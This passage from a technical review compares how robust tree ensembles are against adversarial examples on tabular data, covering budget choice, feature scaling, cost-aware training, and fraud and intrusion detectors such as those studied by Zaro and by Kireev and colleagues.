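Vos and Verwer tested single trees of depth 4 on 14 datasets, all at ε = 0.1. On some datasets, ordinary trees were much less accurate under attack than GROOT trees, scoring 34% to GROOT's 93% on breast cancer and 17% to 83% on Parkinson's disease. On two others, ordinary training, GROOT and the four-case rule all had the same accuracy under attack, 76.9% on blood-transfusion and 72.2% on haberman.

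The ties are weak evidence about robustness. The features in those two datasets are whole numbers, such as ages, months and counts. If Vos and Verwer measured ε in raw units, a change of 0.1 could not move any value across a threshold halfway between two whole numbers, so the attacker would have no effect. A later result also suggests that they used raw units. On the banknote data at ε = 0.1, GROOT's trees score 94.3% in their paper but 54.1% in the tests by Żychowski and colleagues, although both used the same 1,372 notes and four features. A difference in scaling is the most likely reason for the 40-point gap, so the two budgets probably can't be compared.

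Żychowski and colleagues also used one budget per dataset, on 20 datasets, and computed accuracy under attack exactly. Their evolved forests average 78.4%, against 77.5% for the best earlier boosting method, 70.5% for GROOT forests and 21.4% for ordinary forests. The evolved forests' lead over the other robust methods is often under a point. On the diabetes data, nearly every robust method scores between 62% and 65.4%, while always predicting "no diabetes" would score about 65.1%, because 500 of the 768 patients don't have it. The budget of 0.05 is probably too large for a meaningful ranking on this dataset.

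The comparison between ordinary forests and ordinary single trees, which average 53.5%, is more surprising. On handwritten 1s and 5s at a budget of 0.3, the single tree scores 92.1% and the forest 0%. A forest uses many more pixels, so it probably shares the weakness of the earlier classifier that averaged a hundred weak features. Robust forests don't have this problem. GROOT's average is about one point lower for forests than for single trees, and the strongest earlier greedy method's average is about the same for both.

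The paper also reports max regret, which is the largest gap, over all permitted changes to the test set, between a model's accuracy and that of the best possible model for the changed data. The permitted changes include leaving the data as it is, so a model with poor clean accuracy can't score well. The paper describes the measure as less sensitive to the choice of ε. The measure is sensible, but the published values come from 100,000 random changes and can be far too low. On ionosphere, the ordinary forest's reported max regret is 0.094. Its exact accuracy under attack is 11.2%, and always predicting the majority class would get at least 50% on the same attacked data, so its true max regret is at least 0.388.

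### The order across several budgets

Two of these studies together give a rough robustness curve for forests on the ionosphere dataset. The first two rows below come from Gerlach and colleagues, and the third comes from Żychowski and colleagues.

| Budget | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 94% |
| 0.04 | 83% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 79% |

GROOT leads at every budget compared, and its lead grows from 2 points to 68. The two studies used different forests, so the curve describes the training methods rather than two particular models. The choice of budget still greatly affects the apparent benefit of robust training, even though the ranking never changes.

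*Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* comes closest to a planned comparison at several budgets. It tests eight methods for training single trees on eight datasets, each at three budgets chosen based on the highest accuracy under attack that any model could achieve. The best method, which starts from a GROOT tree and lets a solver improve it for 30 minutes, averages 73.5% accuracy under attack and comes first or ties for first in 17 of the 24 combinations of dataset and budget. The eight methods' averages are within 4.3 points of each other. With differences this small, the ranking could easily change from one budget to the next, but the pooled results don't show how often it does.

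### When the training and test budgets differ

Suppose all honest payments have a value of 0.2 and all fraudulent ones a value of 0.8. With a training budget of 0.1, any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 classifies every payment correctly under attack, so robust training rates these thresholds equally. But a tree that splits at 0.31 misclassifies honest payments once the test budget passes 0.11, while one that splits at 0.5 stays accurate up to 0.3. Accuracy beyond the training budget therefore depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. Robust boosting picks the middle of the equally good thresholds, and the solver-built trees also widen their margins afterward, so both gain some protection against larger budgets without losing accuracy at the training budget.

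A training budget that is too large does harm in a different way, by ruling out useful splits. At 0.35, no threshold keeps both groups safe, so the best robust choice is to give every payment the same label. If real attackers can only manage 0.1, the model has given up a perfect split to guard against attacks they cannot make.

The most common mismatch is testing at budget zero, which shows how much robust training lowers clean accuracy. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* varied the training budget for robust boosting on three datasets. On diabetes and cod-rna, clean accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew, but on the shoe images a range of small budgets improved it slightly. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, robust training at 0.05 lowered accuracy on the physics dataset HIGGS from 76.0% to 70.9%, but training at 0.3 left accuracy on handwritten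 digits unchanged at 98.0%. Some of their robust models needed deeper trees to keep up with the standard models.

The choice of method can matter more than the size of the training budget. On cod-rna, the four-case rule lowered the clean accuracy of boosted trees from about 96.5% to 88.0% with a training budget of 0.2, and to 89.8% with a budget of 0.025, though the models differed somewhat in size. Robust boosting with the smaller budget kept 93.1% and was also more accurate under attack.

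GROOT can also make the defense less conservative through a parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, which sets the share of ambiguous examples that the attacker moves. Someone who expects only a fifth of malware authors to adapt their code can train with ρ = 0.2 against a realistic budget, instead of one smaller than any real attacker would have.

Gerlach and colleagues fixed the test budget and tuned the training budget along with the tree depth and other settings, so the two budgets could differ. The best training budget for a forest might be smaller than the test budget, because GROOT and the four-case rule protect each tree as if the attacker could concentrate on it alone. An attack on a forest has to flip many trees with one change, and some of the required moves conflict. Training every tree against the full budget may therefore lower clean accuracy for protection that the forest's vote already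 provides. None of these training studies reports a direct test, which would train forests at several budgets and score each of them at several others.

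## Studies with realistic attackers in security and finance

Most of the comparisons so far give the attacker the same ε for every feature. That is reasonable for images, where every feature is the brightness of a pixel. But a payment record mixes dollars, dates, card types and devices, and a fraudster can alter some of these for very little money and others not at all. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) gives the example of a fraudster who raises a payment from $200 to $2,000, or sends it from an iPhone instead of an Android phone. The fraudster is limited by what such changes cost, so it makes little sense to ask whether they are small.

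### How scaling changes the order of models

The same ε represents a different attacker depending on whether features are scaled by range or by standard deviation. Suppose payment amounts run from $0 to $10,000 with a standard deviation of only $200, because nearly all payments are small, and account ages run from 0 to 120 months with a standard deviation of 30 months. A typical fraud lies $300 from the threshold of a model that uses only payment amount, and 6 months from the threshold of a model that uses only account age.

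| Scaling | Change allowed by ε = 0.1 | Distance, amount model | Distance, age model | Harder to fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By range | $1,000 or 12 months | 0.03 | 0.05 | age model |
| By standard deviation | $20 or 3 months | 1.5 | 0.2 | amount model |

The models and the payments are the same in both rows. The order changes because each scaling sets a different exchange rate between dollars and months. One month equals $83 under range scaling and $6.67 under standard-deviation scaling. The attacker needs a change of $300 against one model and 6 months against the age model. These changes are the same size when a month equals $50, so the age model ranks first under any scaling where a month equals more than $50.

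Categorical features make the problem worse. Each one usually becomes several yes-or-no columns, one for each possible value. If a share p of the records has a value, that value's column has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Switching the column on is then a change of 2 standard deviations when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1%, even if a rare device costs the fraudster no more than a common one. The alternative is to give each value a number. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* does this for the protocols, services and connection states in its UNSW-NB15 data, using a scikit-learn tool that numbers them alphabetically, so the distance between two protocols depends on where their names fall in alphabetical order.

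A tiny ε can leave out the easiest attacks. On the IEEE-CIS card-fraud data, Gerlach and colleagues arrived at a budget of ε = 0.000152. Switching a yes-or-no column from 0 to 1 would take about 6,600 times that budget. Yet Kireev and colleagues, who use the same data, estimate that a fraudster can disguise the device type for about $0.10.

Attackers cannot change other features at all. Kireev and colleagues set every changeable feature to zero to measure the accuracy of an immune model, one that uses only the remaining features. On a Twitter bot-detection dataset, this lowers accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%. On the card-fraud data it falls from 75.5% to 68.5%, and on home-loan data from 68.0% to 55.6%. All three immune models beat random guessing, but they are immune only if the list of changeable features is complete.

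### Four detectors and an attacker who controls half the features

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, compared tree ensembles with neural networks against a more restricted attacker. The data came from a corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of normal and malicious network traffic. Each record, called a flow, summarizes one connection between two computers. Zaro removed duplicates and flows with conflicting labels, leaving about 1.7 million flows.

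The four detectors are a random forest of 100 trees, XGBoost with 300 trees, and two neural networks, a 1D-CNN and an FT-Transformer. The 1D-CNN slides small filters along the list of features, and the FT-Transformer learns which features to combine. Each detector raises an alarm when a flow scores higher than 99% of the benign flows in a validation set, which gives all four a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Zaro ran every experiment with five random seeds, which changed both the data samples and the models.

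The attacker may change 42 of the 82 features. These cover the number, size and timing of the packets he sends, along with totals such as the flow's duration. He can't change the server's replies or the protocol flags. Zaro takes logarithms before standardizing, so a step of ε roughly multiplies a feature by some factor instead of adding to it. The median factor is 1.18 at ε = 0.05, 1.9 at 0.2 and 5.0 at 0.5. The factor also varies between features, and at ε = 0.5 the middle half range from 2.4 to 13. After each attack, Zaro clips values to the range of the training data, rounds counts to whole numbers and puts each minimum, mean and maximum back in order.

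The main black-box attack, SimBA, goes through the changeable features in random order, tries moving each one up or down by ε, and keeps any change that lowers the detector's score. The table shows the percentage of malicious flows that each detector still catches.

| Budget ε | Median factor | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
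| 0.05 | 1.18 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| 0.1 | about 1.4 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 18.7 | 66.7 |

The two networks are level at a budget of 0.1 but 48 points apart at 0.5, a gap that could not be predicted from the results at 0.1. The 1D-CNN's result at 0.5 ranged from 7.1% to 31.5% across seeds, but its sharp drop is not due to one bad run. Zaro treats 0.5 as a stress test, since few attackers could multiply so many features by five, and considers budgets up to 0.2 plausible.

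Overall accuracy would understate the collapse in detection, because most of the test flows are benign. If the flows Zaro attacked are typical, the 1D-CNN would still classify about 77% of flows correctly while missing four in five attacks.

A weaker attack would also hide this. Zaro computed attacks on a substitute network and tried them on the four detectors. At a budget of 0.5, the 1D-CNN still caught 75.8% of the malicious flows under the strongest of these attacks.

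Many of the altered flows have inconsistent features. For example, a flow's bytes per second should equal its total bytes divided by its duration, but an attack that changes each feature separately breaks this rule. Zaro checked eight such identities and found that between 74% and 93% of altered flows violated them, depending on the attack and the budget. Recalculating the dependent features after every step hardly affected the tree ensembles. For budgets up to 0.2, recalculating raised the 1D-CNN's worst result from 90.9% to 94.3% and lowered the FT-Transformer's from 94.6% to 93.2%, reversing their order. These differences are within the variation between seeds, so the order of the two networks at 0.2 is not settled.

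### Black-box and exact search on the trees

SimBA tries only the two ends of each feature's allowed interval, so it can miss a region between two thresholds where a tree ensemble would fail. Zaro therefore ran two more searches on the trees. One tries values on both sides of each threshold the attacker can reach, one feature at a time. The other solves the mixed-integer program exactly, with the same 42 features and the same rules about counts and averages. The table gives detection rates in percent at ε = 0.5. Results for the exact search are ranges because the solver left some flows undecided.

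| Search | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| Threshold by threshold | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Exact | 98.8 to 99.3 | 99.3 to 99.7 |

The forest ranks slightly ahead of XGBoost under SimBA and slightly behind it under exact search, but neither margin is large enough to show which model ranks first. SimBA attacked 2,253 flows per seed, while the other two searches used at most 200 flows from each type of attack, about 1,030 in total, so half a percentage point in their results is about five flows. The XGBoost figures are also slightly inconsistent. The threshold search found attacks on 0.8% of the flows, but under exact search attacks exist for at most 0.7%. Both figures can't be correct for the same flows under the same rules, so differences in the samples, the rules or the rounding matter about as much as the choice of model.

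The exact results show that both tree ensembles are robust to this attacker, and don't just appear robust because the search for attacks was weak.

Tree ensembles were the easiest models to fool in the 2016 experiment on handwritten digits, but the attacker there could change every pixel, while the attacker in the new study can change only 42 of the 82 features. Forests and XGBoost also did badly on network traffic in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, which lets the attacker change every feature. Zaro suggests that many of the trees' splits in the new study use the server's replies and protocol flags, which the attacker can't change, but did not test this. If the explanation is right, the trees should become much easier to fool when the attacker can change all 82 features, or when the trees are trained on only the 42 changeable ones.

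The alarm threshold may also help. If nearly all benign flows get scores close to zero, a detector can raise an alarm at a low score and still have few false alarms. An attacker then has to get almost every tree in the forest to classify a flow as benign, not just half. This might explain why the trees did better than in older experiments, but not why they beat the networks, whose thresholds follow the same rule.

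### Detection of new kinds of attack

Security researchers sometimes use altered versions of known attacks as stand-ins for unseen ones. Zaro had planned to do the same but added a check, which the stand-ins failed. For each of six attack families, Zaro retrained the detectors on benign traffic and the other five families, then measured how many flows of the omitted family they caught, again with 1% false alarms.

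| Family left out of training | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding (DoS) | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed flooding (DDoS) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| Average | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |
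| *Known attacks, worst result for ε up to 0.2* | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |

The forest and XGBoost tie on altered versions of known attacks but are 36 points apart on new families. The two networks switch order between these two measures. The trees rank above the networks on both, but the rank correlation over the four models is 0.60, and about one in five random orderings would match or exceed that correlation.

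Some of these figures are unreliable because the botnet and web-attack tests have only 221 and 32 flows per seed. Without those two families, the averages are 76.0% for the forest and 53.0% for XGBoost, so the forest still leads, but by less. The results also depend heavily on which flows are in the training sample. The forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans with two of the seeds and about 25% with the other three.

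The forest also led on a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, catching 83.3% of new families to XGBoost's 71.0%. Under attack, the forest scored 99.8% and XGBoost 99.1%. When Zaro retrained both models on the first dataset to name the type of attack instead of only flagging it, XGBoost's average on new families rose to 52.7% and the forest's fell to 67.0%. This shrank the gap from 36 points to 14, so the training labels matter as well as the type of ensemble.

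The failure follows from the definition of accuracy under attack at ε, which depends only on inputs within ε of the test examples. A port scan differs too much from a flood of requests to fall within a small ε. Raising ε doesn't solve the problem, because a budget large enough to reach the new attack family also admits a vast number of inputs that no attacker would produce.

The gap between the two tree ensembles would also not show up in the area under the ROC curve, a common measure of the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign flow. On the new families it is 0.963 for the forest and 0.966 for XGBoost. Both models rank most new attacks above most benign traffic, but an operator with a 1% false-alarm limit would see only the highest-scoring flows, and XGBoost places far fewer of the new attacks among them than the forest does.

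### Budgets measured in cost

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* rates the cost to an attacker of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. This describes the attacker's costs more precisely than a list of the features he can change. The paper's Twitter spam-link detector uses 25 features. Spammers can send fewer tweets at negligible cost, but sending many more would make the account conspicuous. Putting a malicious page on more servers is expensive, because the spammer has to rent them from hosts that ignore complaints.

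In a small example from the paper, a tree trained against equal changes in every direction classifies three of four points correctly, with or without an L-infinity attack. Real attackers can raise the first feature further than they can lower it and can barely move the second. The tree gets only two points right against them. A tree trained on these limits gets all four right.

The spam detectors described earlier were trained with the same ε for every feature. The paper also evaluates 19 trained with limits that depend on each feature's cost. It uses the exact solver to find the lowest-cost way to evade each model under several cost functions. Cost function 1 assigns a cost of 1, 2 or 4 per unit of change to negligible-, low- and medium-cost features, respectively, and forbids changes to high-cost ones. Cost function 2 assigns 1 to negligible-cost features, 2 to low-cost features and 3 to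 both medium- and high-cost features. The table gives average evasion costs for some of the models, using the paper's labels for the cost-aware ones.

| Model | Clean accuracy | False alarms | Cost function 1 | Cost function 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Same ε, 0.03 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Same ε, 0.05 | 94.51% | 7.27% | 0.133 | 0.109 |
| Same ε, 0.10 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 | 0.133 |
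| Cost-aware, M1 | 98.24% | 2.05% | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| Cost-aware, M6 | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Cost-aware, M13 | 94.54% | 5.91% | 0.109 | 0.090 |

M1 is harder to evade than the model trained with ε = 0.03 under the first cost function, but easier under the second. This is probably because M1's training assumed that attackers could not change the high-cost features. Relying on those features is safe under that assumption, but the second cost function lets attackers change them at a cost. M6's training allowed for small changes to those features, and M6 is harder to evade than the ε = 0.03 model under both cost functions, with higher accuracy and half the false alarms.

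The paper presents this as an advantage of cost-aware training, which is true at low false-alarm rates. But the models trained with ε = 0.05 and 0.10 have higher evasion costs than any of the 19 cost-aware models. The ε = 0.05 model has almost the same clean accuracy as M13 and a higher evasion cost under all four of the paper's cost functions. It also raises more false alarms, which tends to make evasion harder because a spammer has to look more innocent to get past a detector that flags more cases. A fair comparison would first set the same false-alarm rate for every model, as Zaro did.

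Training against larger changes did not always help. M1 is one of five models trained with the same proportions between costs but increasingly wide limits. The model with limits four times as wide as M1's had a lower average evasion cost under the first cost function, 0.034 compared with 0.099 for M1, and its clean accuracy fell to 93.85%.

Kireev and colleagues measure the attacker's costs in dollars. For card fraud, they use prices from illegal online markets to estimate that disguising the device costs $0.10, a new email address $0.20 and a different type of card $20. A defender doesn't need exact prices, because a model that is safe at an underestimate of the attacker's costs is also safe at the true ones.

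They also consider what the attacker stands to gain. A fraudster who wants a profit of at least τ will attack only if the gain g minus the cost c is at least τ. Each example therefore has its own budget, g − τ, instead of a shared ε. For the same τ, a $500 fraud gives the attacker a larger budget than a $15 fraud.

| | Cheapest way to evade, $15 fraud | Cheapest way to evade, $500 fraud | Frauds caught, budget of $10 | Lost to a fraudster seeking any profit |
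|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | $0.30 | impossible | 1 of 2 | $15 |
| Second model | $20 | $20 | 2 of 2 | $500 |

The second model is better against a fraudster who can spend up to $10 on each attempt. But a fraudster who wants a profit will buy a $20 card to steal $500, though not to steal $15. Against this fraudster, each model catches one fraud, and the second loses over thirty times as much money as the first.

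On the bot-detection data, 80% of attacks succeed when each may cost up to $1,000, but only 22% succeed when an attack can't cost more than it gains. Both figures are averages over logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network called TabNet. The 22% depends on a rather arbitrary assumption, because the paper uses an account's number of followers as the gain, which amounts to valuing each follower at a dollar.

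On the card-fraud data, attackers could fool TabNet almost every time, and their success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower. Logistic regression is still not a good choice, because its clean accuracy is only 62%, below the 68.5% of the baseline that ignores all the features attackers can change and so can't be fooled.

A defense trained for the wrong budget can be worse than no defense. On the loan data, profit-seeking attackers got a higher return against one network trained for a fixed cost budget of 4,000 than against an undefended network. It is unknown whether this happens with trees, because the paper's defenses work only on models with a gradient. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) measures the effect of attacks on credit data in portfolio losses, but it also tests only a neural network and leaves boosted trees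 to future work.

### A composite score with a penalty for implausible changes

The studies above rule out impossible changes before they count successful attacks. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) introduces AURORA, a tool that can do the same. AURORA also discounts implausible attacks afterwards and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100.

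To measure plausibility, the tool adds the straight-line distance over the numerical features to the number of yes-or-no columns that changed. It compares the total with a threshold, which is 2 for each categorical feature plus the absolute median of each numerical one. An attack within the threshold counts in full. Beyond it, the weight falls steadily, to a tenth at twice the threshold and then toward zero. The final score is

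100 − (T + M + D) / 3

where T is the percentage of attacks that reach a chosen wrong class and M is the percentage of predictions that change, both after the discount. D is the percentage of clean accuracy lost, without any discount. The standard version of the score averages over all the attacks, and the worst-case version takes the most effective one for each goal.

Silva and colleagues tried the tool on CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, trained to classify network traffic from two numerical and two categorical features. The model's clean accuracy on 1,000 test flows is 99.3%. The table gives the two scores and the model's accuracy under attacks that aim for any wrong class. In the constrained versions, every categorical feature ends up with exactly one valid value.

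| | Constrained | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| A2PM, designed for tabular data | 11.3% | – |
| HopSkipJump | 57.3% | 18.8% |
| Boundary Attack | 90.1% | 31.2% |
| ZOO | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Standard score | 65 | 83 |
| Worst-case score | 13 | 73 |

The unconstrained attacks lowered accuracy more but produced invalid data, with values as high as 247,739 in columns that should hold 0 or 1. The discount cuts HopSkipJump's share of changed predictions from 81.8% to 0.12%. As a result, the model gets a worst-case score of 73, which the tool labels "robust", although a valid attack leaves it with 11.3% accuracy. Silva and colleagues warn against trusting the 73 because it comes from unsuitable attacks. The discount itself is the problem, because it makes the formula treat an impossible attack as one that the model largely withstood, when such an attack is not evidence of either robustness or weakness.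 The score would be close to 100 if D were discounted too.

The standard score has a similar weakness, because adding attacks that fail raises a model's score. ZOO, an attack that struggles with trees, never fooled CatBoost. Recalculating CatBoost's constrained score without ZOO lowers it from 65 to about 54, which moves the model from "robust" to "moderately robust".

The plausibility test is also loose for the two categorical features, protocol and connection state, which contribute 4 of this dataset's threshold of about 4.03. An attack can therefore replace both and still count in full. The tool checks that each feature has one valid value, but not that real traffic could contain the combination.

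Silva and colleagues tested only one model, so we can't tell from their results whether the score ranks models well. Judging by its formula, it could rank them badly, because a classifier that always gives the same answer would score 100 whatever its accuracy. For an accurate model, M and D are also nearly equal (89.2 and 88.6 for A2PM), so the score counts much the same failure twice. The 11.3% is more useful for choosing between models, because one can compare it directly with clean accuracy and with the accuracy of a constant answer or of a model that ignores the changeable features.
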